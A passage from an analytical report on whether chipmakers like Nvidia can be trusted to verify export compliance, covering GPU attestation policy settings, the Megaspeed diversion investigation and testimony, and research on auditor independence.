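The example may be even more lenient. The measurement field contains "success" or "fail", but the rule doesn't check which. Rego treats any text as true, so the rule on its own would accept "fail". It would also accept an empty list of GPUs, because a condition on every item in an empty list is always met. Other steps in Nvidia's software may catch both cases, but anyone adapting the example should compare the field with "success" and check the number of GPUs against an inventory.

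A pass also covers less than the term "driver measurements" suggests. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user loaded a modified kernel driver, which runs on the host computer, and found that the check still passed. According to the reply, Nvidia's attestation measures the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU but doesn't check the kernel driver directly. A regulator that relies on software on the host, such as the Fleet Intelligence agent, would need separate evidence about the host.

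### Missing and stale evidence

If NRAS can't process a request, it returns an error code and an empty claim, according to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python software. That response is neither a pass nor a fail, so someone has to decide what it means for compliance.

Attestation may be missing for an innocent reason, such as a GPU being switched off for repair or a request timing out. Nvidia announced that its attestation services would require an account key from August 2025, so a customer with an expired key could lose access. Fleet Intelligence can't attest Hopper GPUs, so a policy that excuses all missing attestation would permanently excuse every Hopper GPU.

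The nonce shows that a response is new but doesn't limit the time between responses. Fleet Intelligence runs its check daily, but no public setting counts, say, three missed days as a failure.

If each GPU in a fleet of 10,000 has an independent 2% chance of missing a daily check, about 200 will miss it on any given day. The chance that a particular GPU misses three days in a row is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, so the expected number of such GPUs across the fleet is 0.08. Real faults cluster, since one broken cable can stop a whole building from responding for a week. But a bad network doesn't adequately explain why one GPU keeps missing checks while those around it respond.

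### Holds and revocations

A hold on a certificate is a revocation with its own reason code. Under the general standard for such certificates, a hold is the only kind of revocation the issuer can later lift.

Nvidia's *Evidence Policy*, the reference page for the verifier's settings, says that a hold on a manifest's certificate marks early-access drivers or firmware. The default policy accepts only certificates with the status "good", so it rejects those on hold. Whoever runs the verifier can allow holds with one switch. Nvidia's *Attestation SDK APIs* lists the switch for the older Python software as NV_ALLOW_HOLD_CERT, which is off by default.

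Allowing a hold adds a warning to the detailed claims, but a relying party that reads only the overall true-or-false field would miss it.

Holds are useful for testing new software. Nvidia could also place a hold on a version it has come to doubt, which is milder than permanently revoking it, and customers who allow holds would keep passing appraisal. There is no sign that Nvidia has done this, but a regulator that accepts results with holds should ask which versions are on hold and why.

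### When the status service does not answer

The sample certificate status answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours. According to Nvidia's *OCSP Client*, the verifier's software can save an answer until it expires or reaches a time limit set by the user, whichever comes first. If Nvidia revoked a certificate just after issuing a "good" answer valid for 24 hours, a saved copy could hide the revocation for almost a day. The default settings prevent this by requiring a fresh nonce in each answer, but Nvidia lets users turn that check off for high-performance systems that rely on saved answers.

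The general edition of Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that if the software has no saved answer, it retries and then stops with an error. The guide doesn't mention a grace period. NRAS has separate error codes for a failed query, a revoked certificate and an unknown certificate, so a record can show which one occurred.

An appraisal can become lenient when someone decides how to treat a status query that gets no answer. A customer that runs the local verifier also controls the network that carries the query. If the relying party treated no answer as "good", that customer could avoid a "revoked" result by blocking the query.

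Sites with no internet connection can use the local copies that Trust Outpost keeps. According to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, customers need an agreement with Nvidia to do this. There is no public limit on the age of the copies. A regulator would want to see the agreement, because a 90-day-old copy doesn't include revocations from the past 90 days.

Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, offers a more transparent form of tolerance for AMD processors. According to its *Attestation verification configuration*, an operator can suspend revocation checks for up to a week if AMD's service is unreachable. During that time, the software logs a warning at every attestation that includes when checks will resume. The operator can restart the week by reissuing the command, so the cap doesn't limit the total time, but anyone who reads the log can see the repetition.

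### Signal delay and distance

None of the three versions of Nvidia's GPU claims has a field for location or signal delay, and there is no public setting for how much delay Fleet Intelligence tolerates.

A higher limit allows GPUs farther from the server to pass. With a server in Singapore, a limit of 5 milliseconds, or 500 kilometres, includes Kuala Lumpur but not Jakarta. At 12 milliseconds, a GPU in Jakarta, nearly 900 kilometres away, could also pass. At 40 milliseconds, one in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would probably pass even over an indirect cable route.

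Network congestion is a legitimate reason for a generous limit, but repeated tests often deal with it better. Congestion can only add delay, so the fastest of many signed replies gives the tightest bound on distance. A verifier that sends 100 challenges over a day and uses the fastest reply can keep a strict limit without failing many honest customers. If a chipmaker widens the limit instead, it should be able to explain why repeated tests weren't enough, for example because the customer sends all its traffic through a distant office.

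### Human review and reporting

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence shows anomalies, such as excessive power use or temperature, on the customer's own dashboard. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* adds that customers can receive alerts by email or Slack. For a GPU that keeps failing its measurements, Nvidia's general troubleshooting guide advises the user to stop using it and tell the machine's owner. That advice suits a tenant protecting its data, but it doesn't help if the owner is diverting the chips.

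Nvidia has not made public which anomalies would be sent to a person for review. Useful triggers might include a group of GPUs that goes silent overnight, or a GPU whose fastest reply slows from 3 milliseconds to 35. Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board, so a senior person could be responsible for these reviews. It would matter whether the alarms go directly to that office or pass through a sales team first.

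The trigger for reporting a customer to BIS isn't public either. Nvidia might report after one failed check, after the customer fails to explain it, or only after a site visit confirms that the chips are gone.

Delay alone can be profitable for the chipmaker. Suppose the hypothetical customer's $1 billion of orders is spread evenly over a year, and the chipmaker keeps shipping during 90 days of enquiries. It would deliver about $247 million of chips in that time and earn about $184 million of gross profit at Nvidia's latest margin. It could truthfully describe the case as "under review" throughout, so a regulator needs the date of the first anomaly as well as the date of the report.

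### Intel's graded status

Nvidia's overall result is either true or false. Intel instead grades the security status of machines that use Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which create protected areas inside its processors. Intel (2023) distinguishes machines that are current on security patches from those that are out of date and those that are current but poorly configured. The relying party can decide which grades to accept.

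Intel's experience also shows why a verifier may need to be tolerant. In its older system, all evidence went to Intel's service. If Intel had marked every unpatched machine as out of date on the day it released a security update, it could have cut off many machines before their owners could install the update. Intel therefore gave everyone a fixed grace period. Some software vendors wanted a longer period, and others wanted a shorter one or none, but the service could apply only one policy, so Intel chose a default that satisfied most vendors.

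In Intel's newer system, the relying party downloads the status data and does the comparison itself. The relying party can choose its own grace period and can even accept expired data. Intel's *Policy builder tool* (2024) includes a keyword for the earliest acceptable patch date. Nvidia's claims have no patch date, so a relying party has to work from version numbers and find out which versions fix which flaws.

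More control for the relying party also means more work. Intel notes that the default policies for most kinds of protected hardware generally check only whether evidence can be verified, and that establishing trustworthiness takes an additional appraisal policy. An engineer who works on confidential computing at Google complains in the blog post *Move fast, make shit* that verification services all handle measurements differently and sometimes leave the relying party to check them. Even if a well-known service has verified a chip, a regulator therefore can't conclude much without knowing the policy.

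Intel still controls when the new data appears. By default, it appears about six to eight weeks after Intel discloses a flaw, and Intel can delay it further. A relying party can request the data as early as the day of disclosure, but one that keeps the default may continue to treat a machine as up to date for weeks after the flaw becomes public.

### Revoking the chipmaker's own products

The chipmaker has a second conflict of interest because it decides when its own keys, firmware or hardware can no longer be trusted. Revoking that trust would make chips fail appraisal even when their owners have done nothing wrong, and it could hurt the chipmaker's sales.

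A revocation's effect on the customer depends on what Nvidia revokes. In its Python troubleshooting guide, Nvidia tells customers to switch to another version if a driver or firmware manifest is revoked. If a certificate in the GPU's chain is revoked, it recommends that they stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. In Nvidia's sample output, the manifest certificates expire in 2027, but the GPU's certificate lasts until 31 December 9999. If real certificates follow the sample, old firmware will eventually stop passing unless Nvidia renews the manifest's certificate, while a compromised GPU key will stay valid until Nvidia revokes the key's certificate.

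Suppose a flaw affects 10,000 GPUs that a chipmaker sold for $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. At Nvidia's latest gross margin, manufacturing free replacements would cost about $76 million. But if chips were scarce, the chipmaker would lose $300 million in sales by giving the replacements away. Scarcity therefore raises the cost of admitting a hardware fault, even though it lowers the cost of being strict with a customer.

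In 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a machine could undermine attestation on several vendors' hardware. The vendors replied that such attacks lay outside their threat model (the set of attacks a product is meant to resist). That reply is reasonable for a tenant whose cloud provider guards the building, but less reassuring for an export regulator, because the suspect may own the building. The chipmaker writes the threat model, so it also influences which discoveries will lead it to revoke anything.

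Nvidia has already had to judge whether a change to its own hardware was harmless. Some Hopper GPUs have a repair feature that permanently turns off faulty memory channels, which changes the GPU's measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so a repaired GPU can fail attestation. In an advisory, Nvidia said these failures resulted from intentional hardware changes and were "not a security vulnerability". It named affected drivers and recommended an upgrade.

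The explanation is plausible, but a customer's security team largely has to trust Nvidia's account, because Nvidia designed the repair and publishes the reference values. Version 1.0 of Nvidia's remote claims includes a list of the measurements that don't match, but the claims listed for versions 2.0 and 3.0 have only a single success-or-fail field for the comparison. With the mismatched values, another laboratory could at least check whether the differences were the same on every repaired GPU.

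### One fleet under three policies

In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 GPUs, each GPU has at most one fault. All the signatures are genuine, and the evidence is the same under every policy.

| Condition | GPUs | Strict policy | Excuses old firmware and missing status | Also widens the delay limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 9,200 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Superseded firmware | 500 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
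| No status answer | 200 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Outside the delay limit | 100 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Pass rate | 10,000 | 92% | 99% | 100% |

The strict policy isn't necessarily the best. Suppose the customer has diverted 80 of the 100 GPUs that exceed the delay limit, and no others. The strict policy fails 800 GPUs, 720 of which haven't been diverted, so investigators may waste most of their time. The 99% policy fails only 100, 80 of which were diverted. Widening the delay limit would pass all 80 diverted GPUs.

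Now suppose the 80 diverted GPUs are among the 200 with no status answer. The 99% policy passes all of them, and investigators pursue 100 GPUs whose only problem is a slow connection. The pass rate is still 99%, so a regulator that sees only the rate can't tell the two cases apart.

Judging the site as a whole could hide even more. If a site passed whenever at least 99% of its GPUs did, this one would pass under the middle policy with 100 GPUs unaccounted for.

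The verifier could avoid much of this by allowing more than two results. It could pass the 9,200 clean GPUs, set an update deadline for the 500 with old firmware, repeat the status query for the 200, and send the other 100 to an investigator. The customer could keep operating in the meantime without anyone having to record an unresolved case as a pass.

### Telling tolerance from favouritism

Operators have good reasons not to update every machine at once. A faulty driver could stop a whole data centre, so they test each new driver on a few machines first and install it on the rest during a later maintenance window. Networks also fail, and some sites aren't allowed to connect to the internet. So an exception is weak evidence of favouritism unless the record shows how the chipmaker decided to grant it.

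| Exception | Legitimate reason | Record that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superseded firmware | Staged update | The schedule, the deadline and the date each GPU changed version |
| No status answer | Network or service fault | The error code, the times of each retry and whether other customers lost service |
| Certificate on hold | Test of early-access software | The warning, a list of test machines and an end date |
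| Delay above the limit | Congestion or an indirect route | Every signed reply with its timing, and the network route |
| Mismatched measurements | Memory repair | The mismatched values and the repair history |

For each exception, the record should also contain the rule then in force, the name and job of the person who approved the exception, and what happened when it expired. The record should include refused requests too. If one customer gets 90 days to update and another gets 30, the difference may have a technical explanation, but nobody can check without both files. Statistical tests can then compare many such decisions.

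Changes to the rules also need dates, because the code and signatures would be identical whether a change was maintenance or a favour to a customer. Suppose a chipmaker raises its delay limit from 5 to 40 milliseconds. The change looks like maintenance if it follows months of false alarms at many sites and the chipmaker publishes the measurements, but it looks like a favour if it comes the week after the chipmaker's largest Malaysian customer fails an appraisal and only that customer benefits.

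## Examining Nvidia's checks on its customer Megaspeed

Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company under US investigation, is the closest evidence of how it judges a customer, because Nvidia has not published any compliance verdict it reached through attestation. Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a customer and sent people to its sites, but did not check it by attesting its chips. The case is therefore evidence about a seller inspecting its own buyer and does not test the accuracy of Nvidia's software.

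Much of that evidence is testimony from December 2026. Two House committees questioned Jensen Huang under oath on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips, and prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by the start of December.

### From new customer to federal investigation

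Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a customer in 2023. Teter told the House committees that "the diligence process did not find any red flags", according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). He said that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had raised concerns. A new cloud company can innocently lack revenue, since it must buy chips before it can rent them out. But someone else must then be paying for the chips, and it is unclear whether Nvidia asked who, as a careful reviewer would.

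EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts Megaspeed's reported purchases of Nvidia hardware since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, including more than 136,000 GPUs. Megaspeed bought some of this hardware through server makers, so Nvidia's direct sales records would not have shown the full total.

Commerce began examining Megaspeed in 2024 because its own monitoring had raised concerns, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026) summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia was aware that Commerce had carried out checks on shipments to Megaspeed in late 2024. Nvidia general counsel Teter testified that US authorities also asked for records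 around that time, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025, BIS followed up by requesting a broad set of Nvidia's sales records.

By mid-2025 Nvidia was judging a customer that it knew the government was investigating. Wrongly clearing Megaspeed was therefore riskier for Nvidia than wrongly clearing a customer nobody else was watching. Even if Nvidia was strict with Megaspeed, it might be more lenient with customers under less scrutiny.

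### When and why Nvidia stopped selling

The Commerce and Justice departments have said that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list in June 2025, the month after the records request. An Nvidia spokesman also gave *The Wall Street Journal* June as the date, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Teter, who says he personally ordered the block, said under oath that it happened in October 2025. He and Huang also disagree about other parts of the decision. *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (IANS, 2026) covers the Senate appearance in which Huang gave his account of the refused inspection.

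| Question | Teter | Huang | Other accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When did Nvidia stop selling? | October 2025 | Could not confirm the date | June 2025, according to Commerce, Justice and a Nvidia spokesman |
| What did Megaspeed refuse? | To let staff open crates in Malaysia, citing a Malaysian government inspection | Appeared unwilling to let staff inspect some boxes | Reuters describes a refusal of access to Megaspeed's Malaysian facilities |
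| When did Huang learn of the decision? | "Right away" | "Quite a bit later" | None |
| Did Nvidia tell the US government? | No | Did not know the details | A Bloomberg source says Teter told a White House official in about August 2026 |

Teter said he was "certain" about the October block, but he also said, "I'm only sure that we did it in October". An earlier, partial restriction could reconcile his account with the June date, though he didn't describe one. He testified that Nvidia had not given the government the June date, and suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". His suggestion doesn't explain why Nvidia's own spokesman used the June date.

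The date of the block affects how strict Nvidia looks. If it was June, Nvidia acted within weeks of the records request, but if it was October, Megaspeed remained an approved customer for about five months after that request and for most of a year after the 2024 checks. The dispute over access is part of the October version, since Teter said it led him to act. An account that combines the June date with the refused crates therefore mixes two versions of events.

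The quoted testimony describes a narrower refusal of access than the summaries do. Teter recalled his staff reporting that they "couldn't, like, open crates and the like" because Malaysian officials were inspecting the site. Huang also mentioned some boxes of equipment awaiting installation. Both accounts fit a visit in which staff saw part of the hardware but could not examine the rest. Calling the Malaysian government might have shown whether its inspection was real, but it is unclear whether Nvidia did so.

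Bloomberg's source gave another reason for the block, saying Teter told the White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about one of its executives. Both reasons could be true, though Teter's account of the crates is sworn testimony and the publicity explanation comes from an anonymous account of a phone call. The reason matters because a block over refused access is a compliance decision, while one over bad publicity might not have happened without press interest.

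The disagreement about Huang is harder to reconcile. "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it," Teter said, according to Inquisitr. Huang had told the committees a day earlier that he learned of the decision much later, did not recall knowing the reason for it, and considered Megaspeed a small customer by then. One of them may have misremembered. The legal department could cut off a customer without the chief executive if Huang is right, but if Teter is right, the chief executive approved a compliance decision about a customer, which matters to a regulator that wants those decisions kept apart from sales.

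### The missing and uncounted chips

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. If Teter's date is right, this was weeks after Megaspeed had stopped Nvidia's staff from opening crates. Either the staff got into the crates soon afterwards, or Nvidia counted chips they had not seen, for example by relying on the customer's labels. The second is more likely, given Teter's later testimony that the team had not physically verified every GPU and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion.

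Nvidia also said in November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to stop selling to Megaspeed, and that officials had said no. Readers would probably have concluded that sales were continuing, although by either date Nvidia had already stopped them.

The following month, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported more chips than inspectors had seen. Nvidia replied that it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It did not say how many chips it found, so nobody outside Nvidia could check whether they accounted for the whole difference.

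Bloomberg's Mackenzie Hawkins reported three further discrepancies in November 2026, according to Stanciuc. Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low, a shortfall equal to more than a third of the 136,000 GPUs Megaspeed reportedly acquired in total. Nvidia had also told officials that it visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on those two. The hardware might have left before Bloomberg asked, or a subsidiary might have rented the space under another name. A list of serial numbers for each site would have settled the matter.

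Hawkins also found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, after both dates for the sales block. The chips were worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each.

They do not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, because a customs record gives the date goods entered Malaysia, and Nvidia may have sold the chips to a server maker months earlier. The spokesman said that Commerce had allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components after the ban, but 17,544 new chips are unlikely to have been for repairs. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) offers a more likely explanation, reporting that Nvidia may not have told its server makers about a sales block. It is unclear whether Teter meant the October block or later ones on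 companies linked to Megaspeed. If server makers did not know about the October block, they could have kept filling Megaspeed's orders in good faith.

The imports do not show diversion to China either. Megaspeed had facilities in Malaysia, and exporting advanced chips there did not require a licence under the current rules until a year later. The imports suggest that Nvidia's block did not keep new chips from a customer the company had stopped trusting. According to Stanciuc, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026.

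### What Nvidia asked the government

Teter spoke to BIS about Megaspeed in 2025. He had learned that Huang and other senior executives had met a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss a Singapore government investigation, and he understood that colleagues wanted him to "find out what's going on". In late summer, according to Bloomberg, he called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of chip export controls, who referred him to enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

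So Nvidia could already reach the right officials before October. Yet according to Reuters, Teter testified that the company did not tell the US government when it put Megaspeed on the no-sell list. If BIS relied on a chipmaker's verdicts, it would want the chipmaker to report a refused inspection at a customer already under investigation. Nvidia asked the agency for information about Megaspeed but apparently did not report the refusal.

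*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a later *New York Times* report that Commerce had halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, intervened. The timing doesn't establish that Teter caused the halt. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), Commerce paused at the Justice Department's request. On 17 November 2026 the two departments confirmed that Justice was leading a criminal investigation, and civil investigators often defer to prosecutors.

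Later that month, Commerce put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified US goods. Commerce can add a company without proving its case in court, so the listing shows that officials had serious suspicions, not that Megaspeed was found guilty. The restrictions may still let Megaspeed buy less powerful chips (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

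### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia's main defence is that it looked for diversion and found no evidence. Huang told senators that teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found nothing to substantiate the claims. When the House committees asked Teter whether he knew of Megaspeed diverting chips to China, he replied, "I don't think I know that even today." He also said that nobody had raised a concern about diversion.

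The strength of this defence depends on how thoroughly Nvidia checked. Finding every serial number would be strong evidence that the chips were in Malaysia on the dates of the visits, but visits that left crates unopened are much weaker evidence. Neither kind of visit could show who was using the chips over the internet. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". He also expressed the belief that Nvidia had made no sale of restricted chips while thinking that the buyer was a diverter or would become one. These are claims about belief, and a company can sincerely hold such beliefs because it has not checked very much.

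Nvidia can also point out that it stopped selling to Megaspeed without proof of diversion, about a year before the government put the company on the Entity List. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked Teter why Nvidia had acted when no government list required it to. Teter said he wanted his staff to see everything, and that if Megaspeed would not allow that "for whatever reason", Nvidia should block it. A regulator would welcome a chipmaker applying such a strict rule to every customer.

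The third part of the defence is that Nvidia's products had no built-in tracking. Teter compared them to Dell laptops and to Toyota trucks that ended up with the Islamic State. The comparison is fair for chips sold before Fleet Intelligence was available. But Nvidia, unlike Toyota, sent inspectors to its buyer and then announced that all the products were in the right place. Its November 2025 statement is harder to defend because, without tracking, Nvidia needed complete physical counts to support it.

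Location software would not have settled the dispute over the crates either, because a GPU has to be switched on to sign a reply. The software cannot distinguish a boxed GPU from one that someone has smuggled abroad and left offline, so somebody still has to open the box to check.

Nvidia has become more open about smuggling in general. In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. In December 2026 he told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), and he added in written testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public about the risk, citing reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had been found in Shanghai. If correct, those reports would be much stronger evidence of diversion than any gap in an inventory.

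### Leniency, limited access or poor information

Nvidia may have been lenient because Megaspeed was a valuable customer. That would fit its acceptance of a buyer with no revenue, its silence towards the government, and a public statement that went beyond what its staff had verified. It would also fit Teter's indication that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would be worth about $2.2 million at the import price above and would be a small part of Megaspeed's fleet, but a smuggler could exploit this tolerance repeatedly if nobody added up the losses across visits. The committee's summary gives Teter's answer without the full exchange, so it is weak evidence of a fixed rule.

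Nvidia's financial incentive to be lenient was probably modest. If the November 2025 imports of $787 million were all Nvidia revenue, they would have earned it about $590 million in gross profit at a 75% margin. If a stricter policy would have prevented those sales, but other buyers would have taken nine-tenths of the chips, which were scarce at the time, Nvidia would have lost only about $59 million by refusing. The block also counts against deliberate leniency. Huang has acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which is a personal conflict of interest separate from Nvidia's commercial one.

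Nvidia's limited access explains the unopened crates without any favouritism. It could visit only with the customer's permission and had no power to search a building in Malaysia. Its only real threat was to stop selling, and Teter says he used that threat. Limited access doesn't explain why the count was 50,000 chips short, since Nvidia could have asked its hardware partners for sales records without entering Megaspeed's buildings. It also doesn't explain why Nvidia announced that everything was in place when it could have said that it had seen only some of the chips.

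Poor information explains more of the record. Chips passed through server makers, whose sales Nvidia had to piece together, and Nvidia may not have told those companies about the block. Nvidia's spokesman and general counsel gave different dates for the same decision. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, or what checks Nvidia had made. A chief executive needn't know every customer's orders, but Megaspeed had been in the news for weeks by then.

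Server makers can also hide chip diversion from an honest chipmaker. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people tied to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology, including Nvidia chips, to China. One pleaded guilty in October. "I don't know what that case has to do with Nvidia," Teter told the committees. Yet he accepted that Nvidia must not supply a manufacturer that it knows will sell to a cloud company diverting chips. Because that duty depends on what Nvidia knows, it also gives Nvidia an incentive to keep its checks weak.

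This makes it hard to tell poor information from leniency. Nvidia already estimated revenue from indirect customers for its financial reports, so it had some of the data needed for a better count. It may have failed to use the data because it had few compliance staff, because the records were messy, or because nobody at the company gained from finding a problem. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that Nvidia expressed more confidence in November 2025 than its inspections justified. Nvidia could have avoided this even if crates were locked and its records were poor.

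## Comparing the chipmaker with auditors and inspectors paid by those they check

An inspector can let a violation through by missing it, or by finding it and not reporting it. The public record on Megaspeed doesn't show which of these happened at Nvidia, if either did. Audit researchers separate the two. In 1981 the economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions.

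The definition amounts to a multiplication:

audit quality = chance of discovering a breach × chance of reporting it once discovered

If an auditor finds 90% of breaches and reports half of those, 45% of all breaches get reported. The same share gets reported if an auditor finds half of the breaches and reports 90% of those. Someone who sees only the reports can't tell the two auditors apart, but they need different remedies. The one who misses half the breaches needs better access or more staff, while the one who withholds half of its findings needs a stronger incentive to report them. A chipmaker should be good at finding tampered firmware, since it understands the firmware better than anyone. It may be much worse at finding diversion, since Nvidia's staff could enter Megaspeed's sites only with Megaspeed's permission.

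### Future fees and the other clients

DeAngelo also explained why an auditor might stay silent, and Simunic and Stein (1986) set out the steps in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An audit costs most in its first year, when the staff have to learn the client's business. In later years the auditor can charge somewhat more than its costs, because a new auditor would have to pay for that learning again. Auditors competing for the client therefore bid below cost for the first year and expect to earn the money back later. The winner earns it back only if the client stays, so the client can put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave.

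Suppose an auditor expects $1 million in future profit from each client, and one client threatens to leave unless it gets a false report. If exposed, the auditor would lose all its other clients. An auditor with three clients would be risking $2 million to protect $1 million, so the false report is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 50%. With 201 clients, the auditor would be risking $200 million, and the chance would have to be below 0.5%. DeAngelo treated the other clients' future fees as a "collateral bond" and concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones.

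Simunic and Stein were not convinced by the argument, because nobody had shown that audit costs fall in the way it requires, and because they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague.

The argument also treats an audit firm as a single decision-maker. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied the Big Five, the accounting firms that then dominated audits of large companies. Measured by clients' sales, each firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of the business the firm audited, but an average client made up about 8% of the business audited by the local office that signed its report. A partner whose pay depends on that office could therefore have far more to lose from a client's departure than the firm does.

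Reynolds and Francis tested whether this made local offices lenient. Of 2,439 American companies with losses or negative cash flow in 1996, 224 had received a going-concern opinion, an auditor's warning of substantial doubt that a company can survive another year. Companies that mattered more to the local office were more likely to get the warning. In a wider sample, such companies also had smaller accruals (accounting adjustments for money earned or owed but not yet paid), which left their managers less room to shape reported profits.

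Reynolds and Francis suggest that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation explains their findings. They calculated that a claim for a 10% fall in the market value of a company like General Motors would exceed the yearly worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. However, they did not have the actual fees and inferred each client's importance from its sales. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five, and sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The SEC was then considering a ban on auditors consulting for their audit clients. This was a small conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

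### Arthur Andersen's fees from Enron

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, the Big Five firm Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's staff met to discuss Enron, including the conflicts of interest of its chief financial officer, who was also earning money from a partnership linked to the company. According to Fox News (2015), the staff estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and judged that they could manage the risks. Andersen kept Enron as a client then, and again that August after a whistle-blower at Enron raised serious concerns.

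The $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. By DeAngelo's reasoning, the firm had so much to lose elsewhere that one client could hardly have tempted it. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm gave up its licences to practise in the United States. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes that the damage to the firm's reputation has kept it from returning as a viable business.

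So the bond was real, but the threat of losing it did not make Andersen drop Enron. Partners in Houston, where Enron had its headquarters, would have lost much more than the firm as a whole if the client had left. They may also have thought exposure unlikely. Enron deceived Andersen about some transactions, so not every failure was a decision to keep quiet. One disaster doesn't refute an average across thousands of companies, but averages offer little reassurance to a regulator that relies on a single dominant chipmaker as its only verifier.

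### Consulting fees and two measures of leniency

In 2001, American companies began to disclose what they paid their auditors, which let researchers test whether consulting work made auditors more lenient. Two teams published conflicting results in 2002.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, looked for signs that managers had adjusted their companies' profits. They estimated discretionary accruals, the part of a company's accruals that its business doesn't seem to explain. They also noted which companies had small earnings surprises, since a company that narrowly beats analysts' forecasts may have been lucky or may have adjusted its accruals to do so. Companies that paid their auditors more for consulting and other non-audit work showed more of both signs, while those that paid more for the audit itself showed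 less.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that companies that disclosed unexpectedly high non-audit fees tended to underperform their peers on the stock market on the day of the disclosure. The researchers called this "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for the extra risk.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, measured leniency by whether auditors issued going-concern opinions. They found no significant link between those opinions and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees.

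Neither measure is ideal. Discretionary accruals are a statistical estimate, and a reorganisation could cause a company both to have unusual accounts and to need a lot of consulting. A going-concern opinion is easier to observe, but auditors are least likely to risk a favour there because people will check the opinion if the company goes bankrupt. Both results could be correct, since an auditor could be strict about this rare, conspicuous warning and lenient about the hundreds of small estimates behind a profit figure.

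Later work suggests that the choice of measure isn't the whole explanation. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with higher non-audit fees issued fewer going-concern opinions for distressed companies in Australia.

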